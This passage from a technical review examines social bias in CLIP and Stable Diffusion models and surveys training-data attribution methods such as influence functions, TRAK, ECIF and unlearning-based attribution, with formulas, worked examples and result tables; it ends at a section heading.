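When a study compares only a few models, one unusual training run can determine the result. Ghate and colleagues instead collected 131 CLIP models: nine from OpenAI, 29 from Cherti and colleagues, and 93 others from OpenCLIP. They cover 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, and range from 102 million to 5 billion parameters.

The team ran 26 embedding association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. The tests compared how closely pleasant and unpleasant concepts lie to European American and African American people, women and men, young and old people, flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. A positive effect size *d* means the first item in each pair is closer to the pleasant concepts, which matches the bias people usually show. So more "gender bias" here means that women are closer to pleasant concepts than men are.

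The team then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates several influences at once while allowing different kinds of test to have different baselines:

$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log P_i+\beta_2A_i+\beta_3D_i+\beta_4\log N_i+u_{0j}+u_{1j}\log P_i+u_{2j}\log N_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

For observation *i* in test group *j*, *P* is the number of parameters, *A* the architecture, *D* the dataset and *N* the dataset's size. The *β* coefficients apply to all tests. The *u* terms adjust the baseline and the effects of *P* and *N* for each test group, and *ε* is the remaining error.

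Of the factors tested, only the choice of training dataset had a statistically significant effect, while architecture, model size and dataset size did not. The coefficients measure how much higher *d* was for models trained on each of the other datasets than for models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a "person" marker.

| Dataset family | How its makers chose the pairs | Coefficient |
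|---|---|---|
| DFN | Neural networks trained as quality filters selected pairs from CommonPool | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | Common Crawl pairs after safety filtering and removal of duplicates | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | Mixture of public sources | 0.396 |
| WebLI | Google's filtered multilingual web data | 0.387 |
| DataComp | CommonPool pairs selected for quality, partly by CLIP similarity | 0.360 |
| OpenAI | Captions matching a list of common words and names | 0.351 |
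| LAION | CLIP similarity | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Captions balanced across a list of concepts | 0.314 |

The regression with individual datasets did not converge, so the team grouped the datasets into families. All LAION corpora share one coefficient, so the regression provides no comparison between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en.

The significance tests probably give p-values that are too low. Each model contributes 26 results, but the formula has no term for the individual model, so it treats those results as more independent than they are. The formula also leaves out how many pairs each model processed in training. If DFN models generally trained longer, the dataset coefficient could include some of the effect of longer training.

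### Does quality filtering increase bias?

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for quality tends to increase bias, especially when neural networks do the filtering. The main support for this is the DFN coefficient, which is 0.209 higher than that of CommonPool, the pool from which the DFN filters chose their pairs. This is a better measure of the filtering's possible effect than the 0.608 difference between DFN and a much smaller dataset that lacks people's names.

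However, the DataComp dataset, which is also a filtered part of CommonPool, has a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool. LAION, which also used a neural network as its main filter, has one of the lowest coefficients. The evidence therefore applies to one family of filters rather than to quality filtering in general.

The outcome measure is a bigger problem, because eight of the 26 tests have nothing to do with people. The average effect size was 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons, but only 0.25 for race and 0.36 for gender. On the tests without people, effect size also rose with performance on a set of 35 image tasks, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.78. A filter that produces better models could therefore raise the pooled coefficient just because those models more consistently place weapons near unpleasant concepts.

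In the tests about people, the relationship with performance was weaker and inconsistent. Racial effects rose with performance only when the test used pictures for both people and concepts, with a correlation of 0.35. Gender effects fell with performance in two versions of the test. A regression restricted to the tests about people would show whether the DFN result applies to social bias. None of the 26 tests specifically measures a link with crime.

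Filtering could plausibly change associations. *Who's in and who's out?* examines which CommonPool pairs pass a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP. The filter discarded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were already underrepresented, so the filter widened existing gaps. It also favored Western countries, stock-photo sites, and US and British news sites. If news sites supply many of the arrest captions, keeping more of their pairs could strengthen a link with crime, but the study did not train models to test such effects.

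*DataComp* reports that its models, which were trained on filtered data, labeled 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men in FairFace as female. Without the same test on a model trained on the unfiltered pool, we can't tell how much the filtering contributed to these errors.

### Why an earlier study found less bias with larger corpora

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, found that larger training sets went with less bias. They ranked FairFace portraits by similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a good person" and measured the gender balance of the top 1,000:

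$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\,\ln\frac{\text{share of group }g\text{ in the top 1,000}}{\text{share of group }g\text{ in all portraits}}$$

This measure differs from the similarly named skew that Al Sahili and colleagues used. If men and women are equally common in the portraits, a value of 0.20 means about 61% of the top results show one gender.

On one of the study's two measures of ranking bias, where lower scores mean less bias, four OpenAI models trained on 400 million image-text pairs averaged 0.204. Four models trained on 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr averaged 0.238, and one model trained on 5.6 million images and video clips scored 0.292. The OpenAI and Flickr ranges overlap, since the best Flickr model scored 0.206 and OpenAI's B/16 model scored 0.233. On the other measure, that Flickr model had the lowest bias of all nine models.

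Berg and colleagues had only one corpus of each size, so their result could reflect the source of the image-text pairs rather than the number of pairs. Ghate and colleagues could compare corpora of different sizes within some families, and found no significant effect of size. They also tested 131 models, which provide much more evidence about a general trend than the nine that Berg and colleagues tested.

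The studies also compared different size ranges and measured different things. Increasing the corpus from 5.6 million to 400 million pairs raises ImageNet accuracy from 43% to between 59% and 74%. Going from 400 million to 2 billion improves accuracy much less and may mainly change the content of the training data. Berg and colleagues measured only gender balance in search results, whereas the largest changes in the Chicago test were in how often models chose particular crime labels. Berg and colleagues also rejected the effect size that Ghate and colleagues later used, because it changed too much with small differences in wording. These results could all be correct, and none supports a general rule that larger corpora make models fairer or less fair.

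### Successive versions of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion offers a similar comparison for image generators, since its developers changed the training data between versions. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Version 1.5 used LAION-2B-en without a filter for sexual content, while 2.1 used a filtered part of LAION-5B. The developers did not disclose XL's training data. The models also changed in other ways. Version 2.1 has a different text encoder from 1.5, and the denoising network grew from about 860 million parameters to 2.6 billion in XL.

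Wu and colleagues gave each version 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, generated ten images per prompt and ran an automatic safety checker on the images. They also measured gender skew for ten occupations as how far the men's share was from 50%. *Newer Is Not Fairer* applies the same measure to 20 occupations and adds Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

| Version | Unsafe images | Gender skew, 10 occupations | Gender skew, 20 occupations | Men in the 20-occupation test |
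|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 41.7 points | 28.9 points | 77.0% |
| 2.1 | 14.4% | 45.6 points | 31.5 points | 77.3% |
| XL | 11.3% | 49.0 points | 32.5 points | 81.0% |
| 3 Medium | not tested | not tested | 29.1 points | 70.1% |

Unsafe images became less common in the newer versions. Wu and colleagues looked through the images and found fewer sexually explicit ones, but similar levels of violent, disturbing, hateful and political material. A filter for sexual content would produce this pattern, so it is a likely cause of the fall from version 1.5 to 2.1, although version 2.1 still produced nudity when a prompt named certain artists. Only controlled removal of unsafe images from the training data can isolate the filter's effect.

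The evidence that gender bias grew is weaker. In the smaller test, two occupations account for about four-fifths of the increase from version 1.5 to 2.1. The share of men rose from 55% to 72% among cooks and from 84% to 100% among pilots. In the larger test, the overall share of men did not differ significantly between those two versions, and men made up at most 88% of pilots in any version before 3 Medium. The studies used different prompts and methods to label gender. In the larger test, rewording the prompt typically moved an occupation's share of men by 10 to 13 percentage points, much more than the average skew changed between versions.

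Version 3 Medium did better on mostly female occupations, where 45.2% of its images showed men, compared with 65.5% for XL. But 98% of the pilots it generated were men. All versions ran at the same guidance scale and at 512 × 512 pixels. XL was designed for larger images, so the settings may have affected some versions more than others.

Some racial associations changed between versions. For "illegal person", the largest group was Latino in version 1.5 (89.6%), Black in 2.1 (62.8%) and Asian in XL (67.3%). For "poor person", it was Black in the first two versions and Asian in XL (70.5%). "Thug" produced mostly Black people in all three, and "terrorist" mostly Middle Eastern people. Wu and colleagues suspect that XL's developers added stereotyped images of Asian people to the training data, but nobody outside the company can check. XL might also draw more Asian people for any prompt about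 a person. Running "a person" through each version would help distinguish that kind of general change from a new association with poverty or illegality.

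## Attributing a learned image-caption link to single training pairs

Training data attribution gives each training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to one behavior of one model. For a CLIP model that places photographs of one group too close to "criminal", the result would be a ranked list of image-caption pairs that an investigator could inspect and delete. Comparing models trained on two different web corpora can't show which pairs led to a stereotype, because the corpora differ in too many ways.

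The direct way to score a training pair's influence is to delete the pair, retrain the model and measure what changed. Scoring every pair in LAION-400M this way would take 400 million training runs, so researchers estimate the result without retraining.

### Estimating the effect of a removal

The usual tool is the influence function, which comes from robust statistics and which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and $L(z_i;\theta)$ for its loss on example *i*. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimize *R*, the average loss over all *n* examples. Now give example *i* a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the slope of the total loss is again zero in every direction:

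$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

If ε is small, the new parameters lie close to the old ones, where $\nabla R$ was zero. A first-order expansion then gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$$

Here *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which measures how sharply the loss curves around θ*. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/*n*. If *f* is any smooth measure of the model's behavior, the example's contribution to it is approximately

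$$f(\theta^*)-f(\theta_{-i})\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^*)$$

Training on the example moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$, and moving them along $\nabla f$ strengthens the behavior, so the example's contribution is large when the two directions align. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, because one example can move the parameters easily where the loss is flat but hardly at all where it curves sharply.

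To illustrate the estimate, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss for each number is half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. The slope of the loss for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives a change in θ of −6/4 when 10 is removed, which lowers θ to 2.5. The mean of the other three numbers is 2, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

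For a stereotype, *f* could be the effect size of an embedding association test, or the difference between two groups' average similarity to crime words. If *f* is just the loss on one photograph with the caption "a criminal", the top-scoring pairs may have taught the model about head shots or plain backgrounds rather than the stereotype. For language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Under the Influence* scoring each training example on a correct sentence and on a minimally different wrong one, then subtracting one score from the other. An investigator could do the same with two versions of a photograph that differ only in the face.

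Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the formula. Developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, and the loss around the final parameters can be flat or curve downward, so *H* may have no usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard fixes shift the estimate away from the effect of actually removing training data. *H* also has 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million parameters, so practical methods simplify it. TracIn omits the curvature and compares gradients directly, while EK-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time.

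### TRAK's five steps

TRAK, the method Park and colleagues used in their MS COCO experiment, avoids the full Hessian by replacing the network with a much simpler model. The steps are easiest to follow for a classifier. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and let the output function be the log-odds, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The training loss is then $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of logistic regression. Since 1981, statisticians have had a good formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.

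1. TRAK approximates *f* near the trained parameters by a straight-line function of those parameters. Each example is then described by its gradient, a list with one number per parameter.
2. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the list to *k* numbers, typically a few thousand. Random projection roughly preserves how well any two gradients line up. The shortened gradient of example *z* is φ(*z*).
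3. It applies the logistic-regression formula to the shortened gradients, leaving out two terms that made little difference in tests.
4. It repeats the calculation for *M* models, each trained on a random part of the data, and averages the results. This reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs.
5. It moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount λ and sets the smallest scores to exactly zero.

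Together these steps give

$$\tau(z)_i=\mathcal{S}\big(a_i\,q_i,\;\lambda\big),\qquad a_i=\operatorname{mean}_{m}\;\phi_m(z)^{\top}K_m^{-1}\,\phi_m(z_i)$$

Here $\tau(z)_i$ is the score of training example *i*, and $\phi_m$ is the shortened gradient under model *m*. The *k* × *k* matrix $K_m$ is the sum of $\phi_m(z_j)\,\phi_m(z_j)^{\top}$ over all training examples *j*, and its inverse replaces the inverse Hessian. The factor $q_i$ is the average of 1 − *p* for example *i* across the models, so examples that the models already get right with confidence receive little weight. $\mathcal{S}$ is the shrinking operation in the last step.

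CLIP has no fixed classes, but its loss contains two probabilities of a right answer, one for the caption and one for the image. Park and colleagues therefore add the log-odds of the two. With $S_{ij}$ for the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, this gives

$$f(x_i,y_i)=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{S_{ij}-S_{ii}}-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{S_{ji}-S_{ii}}$$

In a batch of three pairs where all image-caption similarities are 0.20, *f* is about −1.4 for each correct pair. If the similarity of one correct pair rises to 0.30, its *f* rises to about +1.5 at a temperature of 0.07. The goal of attribution is to find which training pairs produced that rise in *f*.

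### Pairs that act as wrong answers

The influence formula assumes that each example adds its own separate term to the loss, so that removing the example removes only that term. CLIP's loss breaks this assumption because each pair's image and caption also serve as wrong answers, or negatives, in the matching tasks of every other pair in the batch. Removing a pair therefore removes its own matching task and also changes all the others in the batch.

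The other pairs in a batch could matter a lot for stereotypes. When an arrest photograph from group A shares a batch with a bakery photograph from group B, the bakery photograph is a wrong answer for the arrest caption, so training pushes it away from "arrested". The bakery pair helps widen the gap between the groups, but a search for crime captions would miss it. TRAK's formula treats each pair as one term, so it captures only the pair's own matching task.

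*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) proposes a method, ECIF, that estimates the two roles separately. For a pair's own task, it uses the ordinary influence formula. For the other role, it multiplies the pair's entry in every other task by a factor ζ and lowers that factor from 1 to 0. For caption *k* and the image of pair *n*, the loss becomes

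$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{kk}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}+(\zeta-1)\,e^{S_{kn}}}$$

At ζ = 1 this is the normal loss, and at ζ = 0 image *n* is removed from the task. To first order, removing it lowers the loss by the probability the model gave image *n* as the match for caption *k*. Removing a plausible wrong answer, which researchers call a hard negative, therefore changes the loss most. ECIF adds up this probability over all the other tasks in the batch and multiplies the gradient of the sum by the inverse Hessian, as before.

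The paper prints the fraction for this probability upside down in both its derivation and its algorithm. As printed, it would give the most weight to the least plausible wrong answers. The first-order approximation is also crude for the hardest negatives. Removing a wrong answer with a probability of 10% lowers the loss by 0.105, close to the estimate of 0.10. At 90%, the loss falls by 2.30, but the estimate is only 0.90.

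The experiments provide little evidence about stereotypes in a large model, because they mostly involve fine-tuning a CLIP model on small labeled sets of aircraft, food and flowers. On the food set, updating the model with ECIF after removing a random 10% of the data gave 84.87% accuracy, against 84.93% for real retraining, in a tenth of the time. But accuracy hardly depended on which data the team removed. Retraining gave 84.80% without the "valuable" tenth and 84.83% without the "harmful" tenth. A method that changed nothing might therefore have matched retraining almost as well. Better evidence comes from a test in which the team deliberately mislabeled some pairs, and the eight most suspicious pairs were all among them.

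### Checking scores against retrained models

Looking at the top-ranked examples is a poor test of an attribution method, because people tend to accept examples that look relevant. Park and colleagues instead test whether the scores predict what happens when the training data change. Their linear datamodeling score works as follows. Draw many random subsets of the training data, train models on each, and record *f*. For each subset, predict *f* by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded values:

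$$\mathrm{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\{f(z;\theta^*(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau(z)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Suppose four training pairs have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The predicted total is 4 for a subset with the first two pairs, 1 for one with the middle two, and −1 for one with the last two. The correlation is 1 if the retrained models' results put the subsets in the same order, and around 0 if their order is unrelated to the predictions.

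The team used 100 subsets, each with half the data, and trained five models on each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, TRAK reached a rank correlation of 0.355 using 100 independently trained models, and 0.329 using saved versions from only five training runs. These results are much better than those of earlier methods that use similar compute, but a correlation of about 0.35 leaves most of the variation between subsets unpredicted. A more accurate method, which fits the scores directly to the results of retraining, can require tens of thousands of models. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, almost no one has the resources for even the 500 training runs needed to check the scores.

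### What removing 400 pairs did to CLIP

MS COCO is small enough to retrain models on. Park and colleagues chose 100 random image-caption pairs as targets, none of which the models had trained on. The table gives the average fall in similarity between a target's image and its caption after retraining without 400 training pairs.

| How the team chose the 400 pairs to remove | Average fall in similarity |
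|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbors in CLIP's vector space | 0.11 |
| Highest TracIn scores | no significant effect |

The 400 pairs made up less than 0.5% of the training set. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a fall of 0.36 is large. The TracIn result serves as a control, since it shows that removing 400 pairs does not by itself lower the similarity much. For ordinary links in a small dataset, then, a small number of pairs are responsible, and TRAK can find many of them.

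The nearest neighbors did worse because the training pairs most similar to a target are not always the ones that influence it most. In one example, the pair closest to the target in CLIP's vector space, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score, meaning it weakened the link. A similar photograph with a different caption can have this effect by pulling the image toward other words. For a target that showed giraffes, the nearest neighbors all showed giraffes too, but the most helpful pairs according to TRAK did not always show them. Those pairs had captions containing "a couple of animals", a phrase in the target's own caption. By analogy, the pairs that tie a group's faces to "arrested" might share a newspaper's stock phrase rather than a kind of face, so an investigator who searched for similar mugshots could miss them.

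Text models show the same gap. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short encyclopedia passages and asked it about facts it had learned from them. Removing the passages that TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy on those facts by 34%, while removing the passages that stated the facts cut it by only 12%. This may be because the model had combined other passages or learned from their wording.

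An influential example can therefore lack the property an investigator is looking for. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by splitting a text corpus into sentences with and without a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that had the property, to check that the model learned the property from those sentences, and then ran three influence methods. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the property and the size of the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other tests of language models that found only a weak relation between influence estimates and the real effect of removing or reweighting data.

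### A gender stereotype traced to newspaper articles

The clearest attribution of a social stereotype to single training examples comes from a small, text-only model. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues studied GloVe, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. They trained it on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and ran an embedding association test comparing science and arts words with male and female words. The effect size was 1.14, meaning science words were much closer to male words than arts words were.

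The team then used influence functions to estimate how much each article contributed to that effect size. This is unusually easy with GloVe because, with a few other parameters held fixed, the Hessian splits into a separate small block for each word, and only the blocks for words in the test matter. CLIP's parameters do not separate like this, because every image passes through the same encoder.

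Retraining confirmed the estimates, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985 between the predicted and actual changes in bias across all setups. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed it. Removing the top 10,000, less than 1% of the corpus, also reduced the effect size in word2vec, a different method, from 1.35 to 0.11. Of 36 randomly chosen sets of documents, only two changed the bias significantly when removed.

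For most of the 50 most influential articles, the effect on the bias made sense. Those that increased it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men. Interviews with female doctors and scientists reduced it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science and arts words in the test, so a direct count of those words would have missed them. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that a count-based method picked reduced the bias by 4%, while removing the ten that influence functions picked reduced it by 40%.

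However, the list is short partly because of the words used in the test. Many of the top articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's vector depends on few articles, so a handful of them can change it substantially and shift the average for the whole set. The same could happen with CLIP. A test that includes "mobster" might identify a few hundred film stills whose removal would leave the link with "criminal" as strong as before. Using common words and reporting a separate result for each would guard against this.

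Attribution has also helped with a skew between groups in image classifiers. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) uses TRAK to choose which training images to drop. In a classifier that recognizes blond hair in photographs of celebrities, this raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 45.9% to 90.0%. Reweighting the groups reached 88.4% but required a group label for every training image, which TRAK did not need. The dataset is small and labeled, and each image has one correct answer, so the result may not carry over to scraped captions.

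### When no short list exists

In the COCO experiment, 400 pairs were just under 0.5% of the data. The same share of LAION-400M is two million pairs, too many to read one by one. If 400 pairs are still enough to explain a link in a corpus that size, where they make up only 0.0001% of the data, the investigator has a usable list. If the number of pairs needed grows with the corpus, a list of 400 would explain very little of the link.

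Suppose photographs of group A are on average 0.03 closer to crime words than photographs of group B, two million pairs contribute equally to that gap, and the gap varies by about 0.002 between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Removing the top 400 pairs would shrink the gap by 0.000006, which is less than 1/300 of the random variation. Detecting that change reliably would require averaging nearly 900,000 runs with those pairs and as many without them. Shrinking the gap by 0.002 would require removing about 133,000 pairs, and halving it would require removing a million.

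If millions of pairs contribute equally to an association, an attribution method would still rank them, but the order would reflect only errors in the estimates. The top of the ranking might look convincing anyway. TRAK's last step makes this worse by setting small scores to zero, on the assumption that few examples matter. Those small scores may together account for the whole association. Duplicates cause a similar problem. If the same mugshot appears fifty times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, though the fifty together may matter, so it would be safer to merge the copies before scoring them.

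Evidence from language models suggests that influence is spread across many training documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output back to its training data, a billion tokens of web text. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

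The same experiment also found a much shorter list of influential training data at the level of tokens. Document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers subtracted the influence on non-toxic output and penalized only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. An association may therefore look diffuse only because the unit of attribution is too coarse. For image-text pairs, a finer unit would be a phrase in the caption or a region of the picture.

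It is unknown whether a learned link between a group and crime comes from a few training pairs or from many, but many seems more likely. Arrest captions come from many news sites, and every photograph of another group can contribute as a negative example. Corpus-wide counts, such as those by Girrbach and colleagues, are therefore a better fit than attribution to single pairs, because they measure a skew without assuming that a few pairs cause it. Attribution is more promising for a narrow link, such as one between a rare word and a particular kind of photograph.

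### How far attribution has reached

No published study appears to have traced a social stereotype in a web-scale image-text model to individual training pairs. The closest work either uses large models for other purposes or studies small training sets. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) applies its method to Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION, but not to explain a stereotype.

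In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced the answers of image-reading Qwen and Gemma models to fine-tuning examples. The tasks were captioning, reading chest X-rays and answering questions about photographs. Their method, MOSAIC, uses EK-FAC to estimate each example's influence, then divides that influence among internal features tied to phrases and image regions. To check that these features affected the answers, they removed the 256 most influential ones from Gemma on the photograph questions, which changed 38.3% of the answers. Removing the 256 most active features instead changed 8.3%.

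Yao and colleagues' method could show whether a harmful answer drew on a face, a uniform or a street in the training picture. When they removed the image from the input, the ranking of training examples changed so much that in one test its correlation with the original ranking was −0.80. An investigator who replaced a photograph with a written description could therefore get a very different list of responsible examples. The method has been applied only to fine-tuning data. If an assistant inherited a link with crime from its image encoder, the source would be in the encoder's training pairs, which this analysis does not score.

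The main obstacle to scoring a whole web corpus is probably the need to train several models to average over and retrain many to check the result, rather than storage. If each pair in LAION-400M had a shortened gradient of 4,000 numbers, the size that Park and colleagues used in one CIFAR-10 test, the gradients from one model would take up about 6.4 terabytes. Attribution by unlearning and attribution to whole groups of examples are meant to avoid some of the training.

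Without retraining, disagreement between attribution methods can at least serve as a warning. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that a single kind of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a preferred claim. A developer could, for instance, choose the ranking that best supports blaming a harmful association on someone else's data.

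### Attribution or a toxicity classifier?

A classifier that flags harmful captions takes less compute than attribution and does not require access to the model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on language models in *DATE-LM*, a text-only benchmark. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, trained models on the mixture and tried to find the unsafe examples. In a second version, they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests.

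The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over several unsafe datasets. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores below about 0.01. LESS is a gradient-based attribution method. Representation similarity compares the model's internal vectors for two texts and does not estimate influence.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless data | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
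| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| LESS, on Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Representation similarity, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

The look-alikes barely affected the best classifiers' performance, while attribution often failed to distinguish a refusal from the request it refused. But one classifier, OpenAI's moderation tool, scored only 0.269 even without look-alikes. When Jiao and colleagues retrained models without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, the models became safer, so attribution did find examples that affected safety.

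This comparison favors classifiers because the unsafe examples contain recognizably unsafe text. Attribution could also find accurate arrest captions and the bakery photographs that act as wrong answers, because it scores an example by its effect on the model rather than its wording. The benchmark's factual task is somewhat closer to this situation. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training text with wrong ones, so that matching words no longer led straight to the source. On Llama 3.2 1B, the best attribution method ranked 58% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 55% for representation similarity and 24% for keyword search.

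An investigator who suspects a stereotype could first use a classifier to set aside openly hateful captions, then run attribution on the rest. The scores would be most useful for forming a hypothesis about a kind of pair, such as local crime reports with head shots. Matlin and colleagues argue that such a hypothesis needs its own test, because the model may not depend on the pattern a person sees among influential examples, and adding up individual scores does not give the effect of a group. To test the hypothesis, the investigator would have to remove or rewrite all the pairs of that kind and retrain the model.

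## Attributing generated images to training images

Text-to-image generators occasionally reproduce training images almost exactly, and Carlini and colleagues extracted such copies from diffusion models in 2023. Copies are the easiest outputs to trace because an investigator only needs to search the corpus for a nearly identical image. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Efros and colleagues, 2023) treats copying as the special case in which one training image has close to 100% of the influence. If the prompt "a criminal" produced a copy of a real person's mugshot, finding the original would show where that picture came from.

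Most generated images do not match any training image, as *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) points out, and some combine features that no training image has together. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a small generator on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles. Two standard attribution methods traced these pictures to the blue triangles but never to the red circles. A stereotyped picture of a thief may likewise combine a face from news portraits with a dark street from film stills, so looking for a single original would not explain why a generator draws mostly men of one group as criminals.

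### Making the model forget an image

Researchers count a set of training images as influential on a generated picture if a model retrained without those images can no longer produce that picture. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* avoids the retraining by making the trained model forget the generated picture, then checking which training images the model has also partly forgotten.

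The method starts with the generated image and its prompt, written together as $\hat z$. Ordinary training lowers the loss *L* by moving the parameters θ against its gradient, and unlearning takes one step the other way:

$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat z;\theta)$$

Here α sets the size of the step and *N* is the number of training images. *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter. Its inverse keeps the step small in the parameters that matter most for other images. Otherwise, raising the loss on one image can ruin the model's ability to generate unrelated things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

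The second formula scores each training pair $z_i$ by how much worse the model now reconstructs it:

$$\tau(z_i)=L(z_i;\theta')-L(z_i;\theta)$$

Suppose the loss on one training image rises from 0.080 to 0.095 and the loss on another rises from 0.120 to 0.121. Their scores are the increases, 0.015 and 0.001, so the method ranks the first image above the second.

For a small step, substituting the first formula into the second gives

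$$\tau(z_i)\approx\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta)^{\top}F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat z;\theta)$$

This is an influence function with *F* in place of the Hessian. Swapping the two images does not change its value, so forgetting the output can substitute for forgetting the training image. The symmetry holds only to first order, and the score is an estimate that needs checking against real removals.

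The method is slow because the loss of a diffusion model is an average over many noise levels and many random draws of noise. Each training image therefore needs many passes through the network, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each new output. According to *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, one query over 100,000 training images takes about two hours on a data-center processor. At that rate, one query over LAION-400M would take about a year.

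### Turning attribution into a search

*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* avoids the delay by running the slow method in advance and training a small network to predict its results. The team generated 5,000 images with a model trained on MS COCO. For each image, they took the 10,000 most similar training images and ranked them with a version of unlearning that approximates *F* more accurately. The small network learned to turn an image and its caption into a vector, so that the cosine similarity between a generated image's vector and a training image's vector predicts the training image's rank. Once the vectors for a corpus are stored, attribution is a nearest-neighbor search.

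A query over the COCO images then takes 18.7 milliseconds instead of 2.28 hours, which is about 440,000 times faster. Generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds.

To test the rankings, the team removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images, out of about 100,000, that a method ranked highest for each of 110 generated images, and trained a new model from scratch each time. The table shows how much the loss on the generated image rose, in thousandths. D-TRAK is a version of TRAK adapted to diffusion models.

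| How the team chose the images to remove | Time per query | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Similar image and caption, before tuning | 18.6 ms | 4.88 | 5.55 | 8.02 |
| Distilled unlearning | 18.7 ms | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.28 h | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 |

Removing random images raised the loss by about 3.5 regardless of how many the team removed, so retraining probably causes that increase. After subtracting this baseline, the distilled version had roughly four-fifths of the slow method's effect. Plain similarity had about three-fifths, so it is a reasonable first search when nothing better is available.

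The results also suggest that many training images influence a single generated image. With the slow method, removing 500 images raised the loss by 2.3 above the baseline, and removing 4,000 raised it by 7.2. The few hundred highest-ranked images had the most effect per image, but thousands of lower-ranked ones still contributed. The 4,000 images were 4% of the training set, and the same share of LAION-400M would be 16 million pairs.

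The distilled version learns only how the training images rank, not how much each one contributed, so it cannot show this spread. The team acknowledges this limit, and also that the distilled version, though faster, has the same errors as the slow one.

### The limits of the Stable Diffusion test

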